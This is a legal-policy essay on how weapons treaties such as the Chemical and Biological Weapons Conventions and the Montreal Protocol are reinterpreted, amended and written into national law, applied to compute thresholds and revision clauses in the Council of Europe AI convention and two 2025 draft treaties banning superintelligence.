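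Genetic engineering had barely begun when governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. The parties have since addressed new developments through the final documents of their review conferences. In 1986 they declared that Article I applies to all natural or artificially created agents, whatever their origin or method of production. This removed a doubt about microbes, because the treaty's words about origin come straight after "toxins" and may not apply to microbes. In 1996 the parties confirmed that the ban extends to applications of genome studies. The ban would also cover a virus designed by an AI system, although Article I has never been amended.

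The 1996 conference also dealt with a bigger gap. Article I does not mention using biological weapons, and Iran proposed an amendment to ban use. The conference instead declared that use would effectively violate Article I as it stood. This reading is sound because a state cannot use a weapon without first acquiring or keeping it. The declaration also spared the parties a round of ratifications.

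### Who has to agree

Declarations like these can have legal weight under Article 31(3) of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, as subsequent agreements between the parties about what the treaty means. Later practice counts too if it establishes such an agreement. The International Law Commission (2014), a UN body of legal experts, concluded that both require a common understanding that the parties know of and accept. The agreement itself need not be legally binding.

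Conflicting positions rule out an agreement only on the points in conflict and only while the conflict lasts. Tribunals have disagreed about how close to unanimity the parties must come. The commission cites a case in which the European Court of Human Rights found "practically universal agreement" despite two possible exceptions. A World Trade Organization panel was stricter, holding that even if 76 members followed a practice, this would show only that many members had taken a different approach from the United States. In its 2014 whaling judgment, the International Court of Justice refused to treat the International Whaling Commission's resolutions as a subsequent agreement, because many had passed without the support of all parties, Japan in particular.

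Silence can count as acceptance if the circumstances called for a reaction. In the Beagle Channel arbitration of 1977, Argentina argued that its failure to react to Chile's acts of jurisdiction over certain islands should not count against it. The tribunal disagreed, because the acts were public and Argentina knew about them. The effect of this kind of silence is less certain than under the chemical weapons treaty's no-objection procedure, which gives states a text, a duty to acknowledge it and a 90-day deadline. Without such a procedure, a government that ignores another state's reading of a treaty may not learn for decades that its silence counted as acceptance.

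Some interpretation is uncontroversial. In 2011 the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) encouraged each other to report on certain activities "at least biannually", which in English can mean twice a year or every two years. In August 2026, delegates checked the text in the other five official languages and found that all five versions meant every two years, which was also what states had been doing. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that the delegates then found wording to match that meaning.

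It is harder to say when an agreed interpretation in effect amends the treaty. In its 2018 conclusions, the International Law Commission presumes that parties who agree on a reading intend to interpret the treaty, not change it. It adds that states have not generally recognised a power to amend a treaty by practice. A practical test is whether a careful reader could have reached the new meaning from the original words. The 1996 understanding on use passes this test, but a declaration that only scheduled chemicals are chemical weapons would fail it, because Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention plainly covers others.

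If every party supports a new reading of a treaty, whether it is called an interpretation or an amendment matters mainly to legislatures, which might have had a vote on an amendment. If some parties object, the choice also determines whether they can veto the change. The United States showed the danger of bypassing other parties when it reinterpreted the ABM Treaty on its own. A majority vote on what a treaty means raises a similar problem for the parties that are outvoted.

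### The 2021 decision on nerve-acting drugs

In October 2002, Russian forces pumped an aerosol of fentanyl-type drugs into a Moscow theatre where gunmen were holding hundreds of hostages. More than 120 hostages died, most of them from the drugs. The Chemical Weapons Convention permits the use of toxic chemicals for law enforcement but does not specify whether that includes drugs that make people unconscious.

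On 1 December 2021 the conference of the parties voted to adopt the OPCW's *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021). It treats aerosolised use of these chemicals as inconsistent with law enforcement but does not affect their other permitted uses. It relies on a finding by the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board that the chemicals differ from riot control agents such as tear gas, which irritate the senses for a short time. Chemicals that act on the central nervous system "can have a very low safety margin" when aerosolised, because the spray spreads unevenly, people react differently, and the user needs it to work fast.

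The decision passed by 85 votes to 10, with 33 abstentions, according to the OPCW (2021). It needed two thirds of the 95 states that voted for or against, or 64 votes. If abstentions had counted, it would have needed 86 and failed by one vote. It would also have failed both requirements for an amendment, which are support from a majority of the treaty's 193 parties and no negative votes.

China, Iran, Russia and Syria's *Joint Statement on behalf of 4 Delegations* (2021) argues that the decision was in fact an amendment because it changed states' obligations in substance, so its sponsors should have used Article XV. The four governments considered the decision beyond the conference's powers and without legal effect. Syria could not vote against it because the conference had suspended its rights that April. The Collective Security Treaty Organization, a Russian-led military alliance, also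 insisted on Article XV, according to the Russian state news agency TASS.

Iran (2021) had set out the detailed case in the executive council that March. Its main points were:

- The treaty permits "law enforcement including domestic riot control", so law enforcement must be wider than riot control, and police may use toxic chemicals other than riot control agents.
- No provision or schedule defines chemicals that act on the central nervous system. If the only criterion is an effect on that system, some riot control agents might be covered too.
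- Safety margins vary. Iran accepted that fentanyls can have a low margin, but argued that benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, have a high one. It described one of them, flunitrazepam, as less toxic than the tear gas CS.

TASS reported that Russia's envoy, Alexander Shulgin, complained that the decision did not name the chemicals and that about 10,000 such substances were in use in farming, medicine and elsewhere. This argument is weak because the decision concerns only spraying people with them in the name of law enforcement, so it does not affect their use in farming or medicine.

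Iran's first point is right about the text but does not settle the question, because the permission for law enforcement still depends on the types and quantities being suitable. The parties may reasonably conclude that a drug is unsuitable if nobody can control the dose in a crowded room. The point about safety margins is stronger. The scientists wrote that these chemicals "can have" a low safety margin, and the conference turned this into a rule for the whole class. The decision seems to apply Article II in the case of fentanyls, but it is closer to a new prohibition for a sedative with a wide safety margin.

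A narrower text on fentanyls might have shown whether the objectors opposed the rule itself or only its breadth. Iran had already accepted the scientific premise for fentanyls, though this did not commit it to the legal conclusion. Iran also complained that the sponsors had refused to discuss a definition of the chemicals.

By the International Law Commission's standard, the decision is probably not a subsequent agreement, because ten states voted against it and several explained why they rejected its interpretation. The abstentions do little to change this. The State of Palestine (2021) explained that it had abstained on principle and did not object to banning this use. Quinn (2021) reports in *26th Session of the Conference of the States Parties (CSP-26)* that others abstained because there was no consensus. These explanations show that a state may abstain despite supporting a decision,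 but they do not amount to acceptance.

South Korea, which voted in favour, said the decision created no obligations and only identified a "common understanding", but the conference did not have one. The decision still puts 85 governments on record and would make it harder for police forces in those countries to buy such weapons. However, the *Condition 10(C) Report*, a US government report on compliance, describes the effort as partly a response to concerns that Iran and Russia were pursuing these chemicals for offensive purposes. Both voted against the decision, so it has less influence on them than on the states that supported it.

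### What breadth costs

A ban that depends on purpose is difficult to verify because an inspector cannot measure intent, and a fermenter that grows bacteria for a vaccine can look much like one that grows them for a weapon. A test based on "types and quantities" gives the inspector something to examine, but someone must first decide how much a vaccine plant or a defence laboratory needs. The chemical weapons treaty does part of this through its schedules and thresholds, but the biological treaty does none of it. Negotiators worked on a protocol to strengthen that treaty in the 1990s, but the talks collapsed in 2001.

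Researchers are looking for things that inspectors could measure. King's College London and VERTIC, a group that specialises in verification, mapped the routes from acquiring a biological agent to making a weapon and identified signs that might be visible on each (UNIDIR, 2026). Some of these signs were missing from the information that states now exchange voluntarily. A project in Hamburg is using an AI model to detect whether a factory has swapped its declared bacterial strain for another. These tools could provide evidence of a breach, but states would have to agree to allow their use in plants.

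Vague duties also cause problems for people who want to comply. A company can quickly check its products against a schedule, but under a general standard it has to guess how a regulator will judge its purpose. Some disputes are about facts, though, and a narrower definition would not resolve them. SIPRI records that when Russia denied responsibility for poisoning Alexei Navalny in 2020, it rejected the finding that anyone had used a Novichok agent on its territory.

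### Talks on reviewing the science

Even if a treaty already covers a new technology, its parties need a reliable way to learn that the technology exists and what it can do. The OPCW has a Scientific Advisory Board, whose 25 members serve as individuals rather than as government representatives. The Biological Weapons Convention has no such body, but in 2022 its Ninth Review Conference decided to develop one, along with a mechanism for international cooperation, and asked a working group for recommendations.

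According to UNIDIR, the proposed body would combine an open-ended group, in which any party could take part, with a smaller reporting committee. CBW Events (2026) reports that the working group agreed in February 2026 to fund the committee's experts from the parties' regular contributions. By 18 August, delegates had formally agreed on 90.6 percent of the working group's final report, but any state may reopen the agreed parts if the whole document fails. The working group decides by consensus, and Iran and Russia have raised objections in recent sessions.

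One dispute was over whether the scientists should report every year or only to the review conferences, which meet about every five years. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes progress in August towards annual reports with periodic compilations for the review conferences. Annual reports would be much more useful in a field that moves this fast. The working group's chair, Frederico Meyer of Brazil, warned that if the 2027 review conference only starts a further process, the results might have to wait for the next conference, in 2032.

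The last scheduled session of the working group opened on 7 December 2026. In a video message, UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned that advances in AI and biotechnology were making biological weapons easier to develop, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). He pointed out that the treaty has neither a permanent scientific body nor any way to verify compliance. The proposed body would be purely advisory, so it would address only the first gap. It would still be useful, because a review conference has less to argue about when it starts from an agreed account of the science. But the 2021 chemical weapons decision also started from expert advice, and the parties still split over what that advice implied.

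### A broad ban and a revisable list for AI

The chemical weapons treaty pairs a broad ban in a core article with a list that the parties can revise quickly. An out-of-date list therefore makes the treaty harder to verify but does not make a weapon legal.

An AI agreement could copy this design. For example, a core article could ban any AI system that can carry out most AI research without human help, and an annex could require developers to declare every training run above 10²⁵ FLOP and let inspectors test the resulting model.

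| | Model lacks the banned capability | Model has the banned capability |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10²⁵ FLOP | Developer declares it, inspectors test it and work continues | Developer declares it, and inspectors should discover the breach |
| Below 10²⁵ FLOP | No duties | Illegal, but nobody has to declare it |

The weak point is that a model with the banned capability may become small enough to fall below the declaration threshold. Suppose such a model takes 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train today, and better algorithms cut that by two-thirds each year. After two years it would take 10²⁵ FLOP, which is the threshold, and from then on developers could build it without declaring it. Under the chemical weapons treaty's 360-day timetable, the parties would have to propose a lower threshold after about one year, when such a model still needed three times the limit. If they were late, the ban would still apply,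 but they would have to rely on whistleblowers or intelligence to discover a breach.

A chemist knows what a chemical is for before making it, and so can comply with the general-purpose criterion. Under a definition by capability, a developer could break the ban by accident, because they may not know what a model can do until after training, and tests can miss abilities. Defining AI by purpose would not solve this, because a general-purpose model has no single purpose, and there is no equivalent of an implausible quantity, such as a tonne of fentanyl, to expose a false claim about purpose. It would be better to ban building such a system knowingly or recklessly, and to require a developer who discovers the capability to stop and report it.

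Developers will probably ask for a guarantee that any model below the threshold is legal. Negotiators should refuse, because the guarantee would make the threshold the definition of what is banned, and as efficiency improved, more models with the banned capability would become legal. They could instead guarantee only that a developer below the threshold faces no penalty for failing to declare or test a model, as long as the developer did not know the model had the banned capability.

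The annex could also use more than one kind of trigger. RAND, an American research organisation, applies a graded risk scale to AI tools for biology, such as those that design proteins, to identify dangerous capabilities early without restricting the whole field. A treaty could similarly require light reporting at one level of compute or test performance and full inspection at a higher one. The parties would still need a procedure for resolving disagreements about test results. A scientific panel could report on what a model can do, but governments would have to decide whether that meets the definition. If they disagreed, they would face the same problem as in the 2021 decision, but over a much more valuable technology.

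## How a changed annex becomes national law

When governments add an entry to a treaty's list, the change binds only states. Laboratories and companies are normally bound by national law, so a chemist who makes a newly listed substance for research may break no rule until their own country adopts one. Even if the treaty's list is amended quickly, the change can therefore be slow to take effect within a country.

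The chemical weapons treaty leaves it to each state's "constitutional processes" to put a changed annex into national law, as the OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020) notes. The guidance came out in January 2020, almost five months before the new nerve agent listings took effect on 7 June. It gives dates for reporting to the OPCW but none for changing national law.

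### Three methods

States have three main ways to put a changed annex into their law:

- The legislature passes a new statute.
- A minister or agency issues a regulation under powers that an existing statute provides.
- A statute refers to the treaty's annex "as amended", so each change becomes national law automatically.

A statute gives elected members a full say and can create new offences or powers of inspection. But passing one can take years even when nobody objects, because a technical bill has to compete for parliamentary time.

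A regulation is usually quicker, and it puts the exact wording where companies and their lawyers will look for it. But officials have to start the work and copy the list correctly. In August 2019 a Canadian parliamentary committee pointed out that the English and French versions of the country's import list differed on a family of chemical weapons ingredients. The government corrected the English text nearly three years later, according to the Canada Gazette's *Order Amending the Import Control List* (2022).

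Automatic reference to a treaty's annexes, including later changes, leaves no gap between the treaty and national law. New Zealand's *Chemical Weapons (Prohibition) Act 1996* covers any changes to the annexes that "are, or will become, binding on New Zealand". But the legislature never votes on a new entry, and anyone who wants to know the law has to find the current treaty text. These drawbacks matter most when breaking the rule is a crime.

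Poor drafting can leave it unclear whether a reference to an annex automatically covers later changes. The UK Parliament's *Chemical Weapons Act 1996* (1996) identifies the convention by its date of signature, 13 January 1993, and does not add "as amended". In the version that the UK Government extended to overseas territories, the Act restricts chemicals listed in the convention's annex and reprints the list "for ease of reference". That phrase suggests that the annex itself is the law, and it can change under the convention's own rules. But a defendant could argue that Parliament meant the 1996 list, because the Act has a separate section on amending it, an argument that New Zealand avoided with a single clause.

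### The 2019 listings in three countries

| National rule | Method | Date | Days after 7 June 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia: chemical weapons and import regulations | Regulation | 7 June 2020 | 0 |
| Canada: ban on unauthorised production, possession and use | Automatic reference | 7 June 2020 | 0 |
| United States: chemical weapons and export regulations | Regulation | 7 January 2021 | 214 |
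| Canada: import permits | Regulation | 24 June 2022 | 747 |
| Canada: removal of an outdated printed list | Statute | 20 June 2024 | 1,474 |

Australia registered the *Chemical Weapons (Prohibition) Amendment (Annex on Chemicals) Regulations 2020* on 2 June 2020, five days before the deadline. Officials had consulted industry and found that nobody in the country made or used the new chemicals, or had ever wanted to, according to the foreign ministry (DFAT) in *Amendment of the Chemical Weapons (Prohibition) Regulations 1997*.

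The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (2021) issued the American rule, which also clarified what counts as "production" of a listed chemical. In July 2023 the bureau (2023) amended the chemical weapons regulations again, lowering the concentration above which companies must declare mixtures containing certain Schedule 2 chemicals.

Canada used all three methods. Its implementing statute bans producing, possessing or using Schedule 1 chemicals without the government's permission. The ban has covered the new chemicals since 7 June 2020, as parliamentary secretary Rob Oliphant told the House of Commons (openparliament.ca, *An Act to amend the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act*).

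The Canadian statute also reprinted the original lists, which went out of date the same day. In June 2024 the Parliament of Canada's *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act* (1995) still listed only the original Schedule 1 chemicals. The convention prevailed if the two disagreed, but a reader who had not heard of the 2019 decisions had no reason to doubt the printed list.

The Canadian government introduced a bill to delete the printed copy in March 2020, before the copy was out of date. Neither that bill nor a second one became law. A third, introduced in June 2022, passed the Senate without objection, according to Oliphant, and became law as the Parliament of Canada's *An Act to amend the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act* (2024).

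The two-year delay over import permits probably did no harm. As the Canada Gazette explains, imports of Schedule 1 chemicals are extremely rare, and the only two bodies licensed to possess them were part of the government. The same delay could matter a great deal for a product that companies trade every day.

Sources also give conflicting dates, without explanation, for when the change began to bind Canada. The Canada Treaty Series' *Amendments to the Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling* (2023) gives 5 February 2021, eight months after the OPCW's date for all parties. Anyone prosecuted for unlicensed research done between those dates could cite the discrepancy in their defence.

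Regulations took effect from 0 to 747 days after the treaty change, so the choice of method does not determine how fast a state acts. Political support does not determine it either, since the United States and Canada had sponsored the joint proposal but both issued regulations later than Australia, which had not sponsored it.

These dates partly justify the 180-day wait before the listings took effect. Industry hardly needed the time, but Australia used nearly all of it and the other two governments took longer. A shorter wait might only have lengthened the period in which national regulations differed from the treaty. Governments would do better to start drafting when the executive council recommends a change, which in this case was January 2019, almost 17 months before the joint proposal's listings took effect.

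### Reporting to the OPCW during the changeover

The convention has no timetable for declarations after a change to its lists. A state must declare existing Schedule 1 facilities within 30 days of joining, but that deadline had long passed for most members. The OPCW's staff therefore fitted the new chemicals into the ordinary yearly cycle of declarations.

| Situation on 7 June 2020 | What the state must submit | Deadline |
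|---|---|---|
| Declared facility already working with the new chemicals | Any necessary update to its declaration | 2 October 2020 |
| Undeclared facility already working with them, and continuing in 2021 | A first declaration | 2 October 2020 |
| Declared facility planning to start | Any necessary update to its declaration | 180 days before the change at the facility |
| New facility planning to start | A first declaration | 180 days before operations begin |

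Facilities already working with the chemicals did not have to stop while their governments completed the paperwork. By 2 October 2020, states also had to declare what they expected their facilities to do with the chemicals in 2021. By 31 March 2021, they had to report what the facilities had done between 7 June and the end of 2020. From 7 June onwards, states had to give notice of transfers between them.

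OPCW inspectors were to visit newly declared facilities as soon as possible. If they found work with the new chemicals before the March deadline, they would record it, but the state would face no legal consequences at that stage. After the deadline, any unreported work from 2020 would count as an issue "requiring further attention", and the inspection file would stay open until the state declared the work.

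The American regulations took effect 97 days after the October deadline. A government can report on its own laboratories without new regulations, but it may need them to make a private company supply the information. Drafters could prevent this problem with a standing rule that sets, for every annex change, one date for states to have national rules in place and a later date for the first declarations.

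### Methyl bromide and the US Constitution

In the United States, giving treaty changes automatic legal effect raises a constitutional problem. Congress makes federal law, and the president needs the consent of two thirds of the Senate to ratify a treaty. If a later vote among governments could change what an American company must do, Congress would arguably have given away a power it must exercise itself. The main case is *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006), decided by the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court.

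The case concerned methyl bromide, a pesticide that farmers inject into soil and that damages the ozone layer. In 1997 the parties to the Montreal Protocol adopted an adjustment that required industrialised countries to stop producing and consuming it by 2005, except for uses the parties agreed were critical. The United States asked to exempt about 10,000 tonnes for 2005. After a deadlock in November 2003, the parties approved 8,942 tonnes the following March. Up to 7,659 tonnes could be new production and consumption, and the rest had to come from existing stocks.

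Under the parties' decisions, governments were also to take available stocks into account and allow new production only if stocks were insufficient and users had taken all feasible steps to reduce their needs. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) nevertheless authorised the full 7,659 tonnes and let non-critical users draw on the stocks as well. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, sued. Judging by the record, American stocks were at least as large as the whole exemption for 2005, and the NRDC's expert estimated that the new production and consumption would lead to more than 10 deaths and 2,000 cases of skin cancer.

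The court ruled for the EPA without deciding whether the agency had met the conditions. It held that the parties' decisions "are not 'law' within the meaning of the Clean Air Act" and that federal courts cannot enforce them. The Clean Air Act allowed only exemptions consistent with the Montreal Protocol, but the judges did not regard agreements reached after ratification as part of the Protocol. Judge Randolph imagined a treaty with Germany and France to save fuel. He wrote that if officials from the three countries later agreed on a top speed of 45 miles an hour, nobody would think they had changed American law.

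Randolph reasoned that if the decisions were law, Congress must have either delegated lawmaking to an international body or authorised treaty amendments without the president's signature and the Senate's approval. The court read the statute and the Protocol as creating a political commitment, which governments enforce by negotiation, and so avoided ruling on whether either arrangement was constitutional.

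The result is awkward because the exemption existed only by decision of the parties. The EPA could rely on that decision to allow new production, yet no court would hold the agency to the accompanying conditions. Randolph's reasoning suggests that the two differ because the Protocol provides for the permission but does not mention conditions. This is a fair reading of the text, but it gives treaty drafters a strong reason to put any conditions they care about in the treaty or a binding annex.

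The ruling does not apply to adjustments. Both sides agreed that the decisions were not adjustments, and Congress had expressly defined the Protocol to include any adjustments that the parties adopt. The case for treating an adjustment as American law is therefore much stronger. But if someone challenged one, a court would find it harder to avoid the constitutional question, because the statute is clear. The same would be true of a statute that adopted a treaty's annex "as amended".

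Judge Edwards agreed with the result but stressed that it was narrow, noting that the court had not decided whether judgments of international tribunals bind American courts. In 2008 the Supreme Court held in *Medellín v. Texas* that a judgment of the International Court of Justice was not automatically enforceable in American courts. ELR's *Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA* (2008) reports that the D.C. Circuit rejected a challenge to the 2007 methyl bromide exemption the same year.

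Cotter (2008) argues that the 2006 holding itself violates the separation of powers, because Congress had told the EPA to follow the Protocol. A note in the *American Journal of International Law*, *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency. 464 F.3d 1* (2017), treats the court's constitutional remarks as dicta, comments not needed for the decision that do not bind later courts. That seems right, since the judges chose their reading to avoid the constitutional question.

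### How much control legislatures keep

Simplified changes can bypass legislatures in other countries too. Defenders of the procedure reply that the legislature accepted it when it approved the treaty. This argument is convincing for the chemical schedules, because legislators could read the purpose of the lists and the guidelines for adding chemicals. It is less convincing for the methyl bromide exemptions, because the Protocol left the parties to decide which uses were critical.

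A legislature can limit in advance how far later changes affect national law. In 1998 Congress required the EPA to phase out methyl bromide on a schedule no stricter than the Montreal Protocol's "as in effect on October 21, 1998". Later adjustments could not tighten that schedule in American law without a new statute, but they could still bind the United States internationally because the Protocol allows no opt-out from an adjustment. If the parties had brought the deadline forward, Congress would have had to change the law or leave the country in breach.

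Legislatures can also demand notice, but it has to come early enough to be useful. Canada's foreign minister announced on 10 March 2020 that the government was tabling the chemical listings (WorldECR, 2020). The OPCW's conference had adopted them more than three months earlier, so members of Parliament could no longer affect the result. The United Kingdom has a similar gap. Under a 2010 statute, the government must normally lay a treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days before ratifying it, and the House of Commons can delay ratification. A change that takes effect through states' silence involves no ratification, so the Commons cannot use this power to delay it.

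Legislators would have more influence if the government had to inform them as soon as a proposal circulated. Under the chemical weapons treaty, they could then have up to 180 days to persuade the government to object, without slowing the procedure. The US Senate secured such notice for some New START commission business. In 2004, Germany warned that it might object to the Libyan change to give its parliament time, which shows that a government can use the objection period on its legislature's behalf.

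Early notice would still not give a legislature a veto, because the conference can override an objection. A legislature that wants a veto over some kinds of change has to insist, before it approves the treaty, that those changes go through the full amendment procedure.

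## Revision clauses in AI agreements and published drafts

The Council of Europe's convention on AI can be changed only by full amendment, so legislatures keep the protection that simplified procedures take away. The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened the convention for signature on 5 September 2024. Parties must keep the use of AI systems consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The convention has no annex, so it provides no example of revising a technical annex on AI. Two drafts published in late 2025 include compute thresholds and procedures for changing them quickly.

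### One procedure for the whole convention

Article 28 of the convention (Council of Europe, 2024) lets any party, the Conference of the Parties or the Committee of Ministers propose an amendment. The Committee, which represents the Council of Europe's member governments, decides whether to approve the proposal, and the amendment enters into force 30 days after every party has accepted it. This is a Hard Veto in Bélanger and Morin's terms. There is no deadline for accepting, so a government that never replies can hold up a change indefinitely.

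The United States, Canada and Japan have signed the convention but do not belong to the Council of Europe. If they ratify, they will have no vote in the Committee of Ministers but could block an amendment by not accepting it. Under a proposal reproduced by EU Monitor, only the European Union itself would join, as one party, so a single acceptance would cover its 27 member states.

The convention may not need amending often. Article 2 defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. The definition contains no figures that could go out of date, and the Conference of the Parties can recommend how to interpret the text. But the convention does not cover national defence, and it exempts most research on systems not yet available for use. Governments that wanted to limit the training of powerful models would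 have to persuade every party to amend the convention, or write one of the "further instruments" that the preamble mentions.

A few matters can change without an amendment under Article 28. The Conference of the Parties sets the format of the parties' reports. Each party also declares whether it will apply the convention's principles to private companies or take "other appropriate measures", and it may change its declaration at any time. The EU has declared that it will rely on its AI Act, so it can revise its rules for companies, including the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, without asking the other parties. How the convention applies to companies probably matters more than its definition of AI, but is easier to change.

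The convention is not yet in force. On 23 October 2026, its entry in the Dutch government's Treaty Database, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, listed 21 signatories, not including China. Only the European Union had ratified it. The EU did so in May at a ministerial meeting in Moldova, according to the Council of Europe (2026). The convention needs five ratifications, at least three from Council of Europe members, followed by a wait of more than three months, so it cannot take effect before February 2027.

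### Two drafts of a ban on superintelligence

The first draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a September 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They argue that anyone who builds artificial superintelligence with methods like today's will cause human extinction. In November 2025, four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, published a revised version. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) moved power from a central agency to the United States and China.

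Both drafts ban the development of superintelligence, which they define as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can reliably predict which model would meet that definition, so the drafts also restrict the steps that lead towards it:

- Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, or put more than 10²³ FLOP into further training of an existing one.
- Developers must report any training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP in advance and obtain approval.
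- Any cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip, must be in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.
- An international body decides which research on training methods and AI chips to ban and which to monitor.

These figures are in the articles, although both papers describe them as guesses and say they expect a real treaty to put much of its detail elsewhere. The September paper also acknowledges that its authors are not well versed in international law. It would be unfair to judge either draft as a finished treaty, but negotiators in a hurry may copy whatever text is available, including its mistakes.

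Both drafts sort changes by their nature rather than by their location in the text. The simplified procedure covers "specific definitions and implementation methods", while "fundamental revisions" to the purposes of the articles need an amendment. A test based on location would make the numbers as hard to change as the ban, because the numbers are in the articles.

| | September 2025 draft | November 2025 draft |
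|---|---|---|
| Governing body | Council of 15: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states | Council of two at first: the United States and China |
| Who proposes a simplified change | Head of the secretariat | Head of the technical body |
| What a simplified change needs | A majority of council members voting, if they reach no consensus in 24 hours | Council approval, or perhaps only the absence of a veto |
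| Emergency change | Head of the secretariat acts alone; lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it | Head of the technical body acts alone; lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it by consensus |
| Who can propose an amendment | Any party, if a third of the parties support considering it | The council; other parties can only make recommendations |
| What an amendment needs | Acceptance by every party, or perhaps only no rejection within 90 days | Consensus of the council |

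Both drafts also provide for a review conference every three years.

### How much a technical definition can change

A technical change to the definition of FLOP can move a limit. The definition in *Article II* of the September draft, which the November draft repeats, requires developers to count either the total number of operations or the equivalent number in 16-bit arithmetic, whichever is higher. If the parties decided to count only 16-bit equivalents and to treat an 8-bit operation as half of one, a developer training in 8-bit arithmetic could perform 2 × 10²⁴ operations under a limit of 10²⁴. The parties would have doubled the limit for that developer by changing only a "specific definition".

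The training limit and the cluster limit also depend on each other. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, running at half their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week and 10²⁴ FLOP in two years. The two-year delay is one reason they would leave such small clusters unmonitored. If the parties cut the training limit from 10²⁴ to 10²³ FLOP, the same chips would reach it in 73 days. To restore the two-year delay, they would have to cut the cluster limit to 1.6 H100s, and many more owners would then have to move their chips into monitored facilities. Neither draft requires the parties to review the two limits together.

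A lower training limit could also widen the grounds for using force. Under Article II, anyone who exceeds the training limits without authorisation is presumed to be trying to build superintelligence. Article XII allows a state to respond to such an attempt with "Protective Actions", which can include cyber sabotage and military strikes on AI hardware, provided they are necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Even so, a mistake in the training limits could do much more damage than one in the chemical schedules.

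Neither draft settles which procedure applies to the definition of superintelligence. The simplified procedure covers definitions needed to implement later articles, but the basic ban is in Article I. A careful lawyer would probably conclude that redefining superintelligence requires an amendment, but the drafters should say so expressly because this is the most important definition in the treaty.

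### Conflicting rules in the September draft

Paragraphs 4 and 5 of *Article XIV* in the September draft have different consequences when a state does nothing. Paragraph 4 requires every party to accept an amendment. Under paragraph 5, an amendment that the council recommends passes unless a party rejects it within 90 days. If the treaty had 150 parties and 149 accepted a recommended amendment but the last never replied, the amendment would fail under paragraph 4 and pass under paragraph 5.

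Paragraph 5 resembles the chemical weapons treaty's no-objection procedure but is not restricted to technical changes. Counting silence as acceptance would reconcile the two paragraphs, but a government could then lose its veto over a core article by missing a letter. Reading paragraph 5 as confined to technical changes would also reconcile them and is safer, but it leaves the paragraph with little purpose, because the council can already make technical changes by majority vote under Article III. Deleting paragraph 5 or limiting it to the annexes would be better.

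The rules on annexes also need attention. Article III lets the Conference of the Parties revise annexes on the council's recommendation but does not specify the majority required. It also lets the secretariat and the council change technical definitions. Article II partly defines an AI chip and notes that an annex would have to make the definition more precise. If the council narrowed that definition by majority vote, an objecting state could argue that only the conference had the power to do so.

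The voting rules also make it harder to grant one exception than to relax the limit for everyone. Under *Article IV*, exempting a safe activity, such as work on self-driving cars, from the training limit takes two thirds of the council, or ten votes if all 15 members count. Raising the limit takes only a simple majority of those voting, which is eight states if all members vote and six with a bare quorum of ten. Eight states that failed to win an exemption could therefore get what they wanted by raising the limit for the whole world.

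Those eight states might include neither the United States nor China, because the permanent members have guaranteed seats but no veto. Neither government seems likely to accept that. The November draft solves this problem but creates others.

### Gaps in the November draft

In the November draft, the technical body can propose changes to definitions and safeguards "as necessary to implement" six listed articles. Article VIII, on restricted research, is missing from both that list and the list of simplified changes in Article XIV. But Article VIII lets the technical body redefine restricted research "in accordance with the process described in Article III".

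On a literal reading, the head of the technical body could change the limits on research for 30 days in an emergency but could not propose the same change in the ordinary way. This is almost certainly an oversight, since the September draft includes Article VIII in both lists and Scher and colleagues' notes assume that the simplified procedure applies. But a researcher prosecuted for work that the technical body had banned through that procedure could make a non-frivolous argument that the ban was invalid.

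It is also unclear whether a simplified change needs the council's approval or only the absence of a veto. Under Article III, the technical body proposes changes, and the council's "proactive" decisions require consensus. But Article IV says the technical body "may modify" the training limits, and Article XIV lets it change definitions subject to the council's veto. Suppose the technical body wants to cut the limit from 10²⁴ to 3 × 10²³ FLOP, and the United States agrees but China does not respond. The limit stays the same if the change needs approval, but falls if it needs only the absence of a veto.

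Under the veto reading, the draft also lacks a deadline for vetoes. Developers could not know when a new limit was final, and a government might try to veto it a year later, after others had dismantled equipment to comply. A clause that put each change into effect after, say, 14 days unless a council member vetoed it would settle both questions.

The approval reading has a different drawback. It almost abolishes the distinction between the tiers, because a simplified change and an amendment to any core article would both need the agreement of the United States and China. The main differences would be that the council starts an amendment itself and must send all parties its reasons. Scher and colleagues write that major revisions require "substantial support from the parties", but the draft requires support only from the council.

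The November council could rewrite the whole agreement, including the article on its own powers, and the change would take effect as soon as the council's members agreed. The other parties have no vote on amendments and no right to opt out. This goes well beyond the precedents. Even the Partial Test Ban Treaty requires a majority of all parties for an amendment, and the IAEA's Board can change only two lists.

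Article XIV does not specify whom an amendment binds. The natural reading is that it binds every party, since the council can bring it into force on its own. But a state that disliked an amendment might invoke the default rule in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties and keep to the old text. If the drafters mean to override that rule, adding "for all Parties" would help.

### Thirty days without a vote

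Both drafts give one official an emergency power to immediately change the training limits, the size of chip clusters or the boundaries of restricted research if "inaction poses a security risk". The change lasts 30 days and then needs the council's approval. This expiry date is a clear improvement on the 1961 drug convention, whose provisional controls have no time limit.

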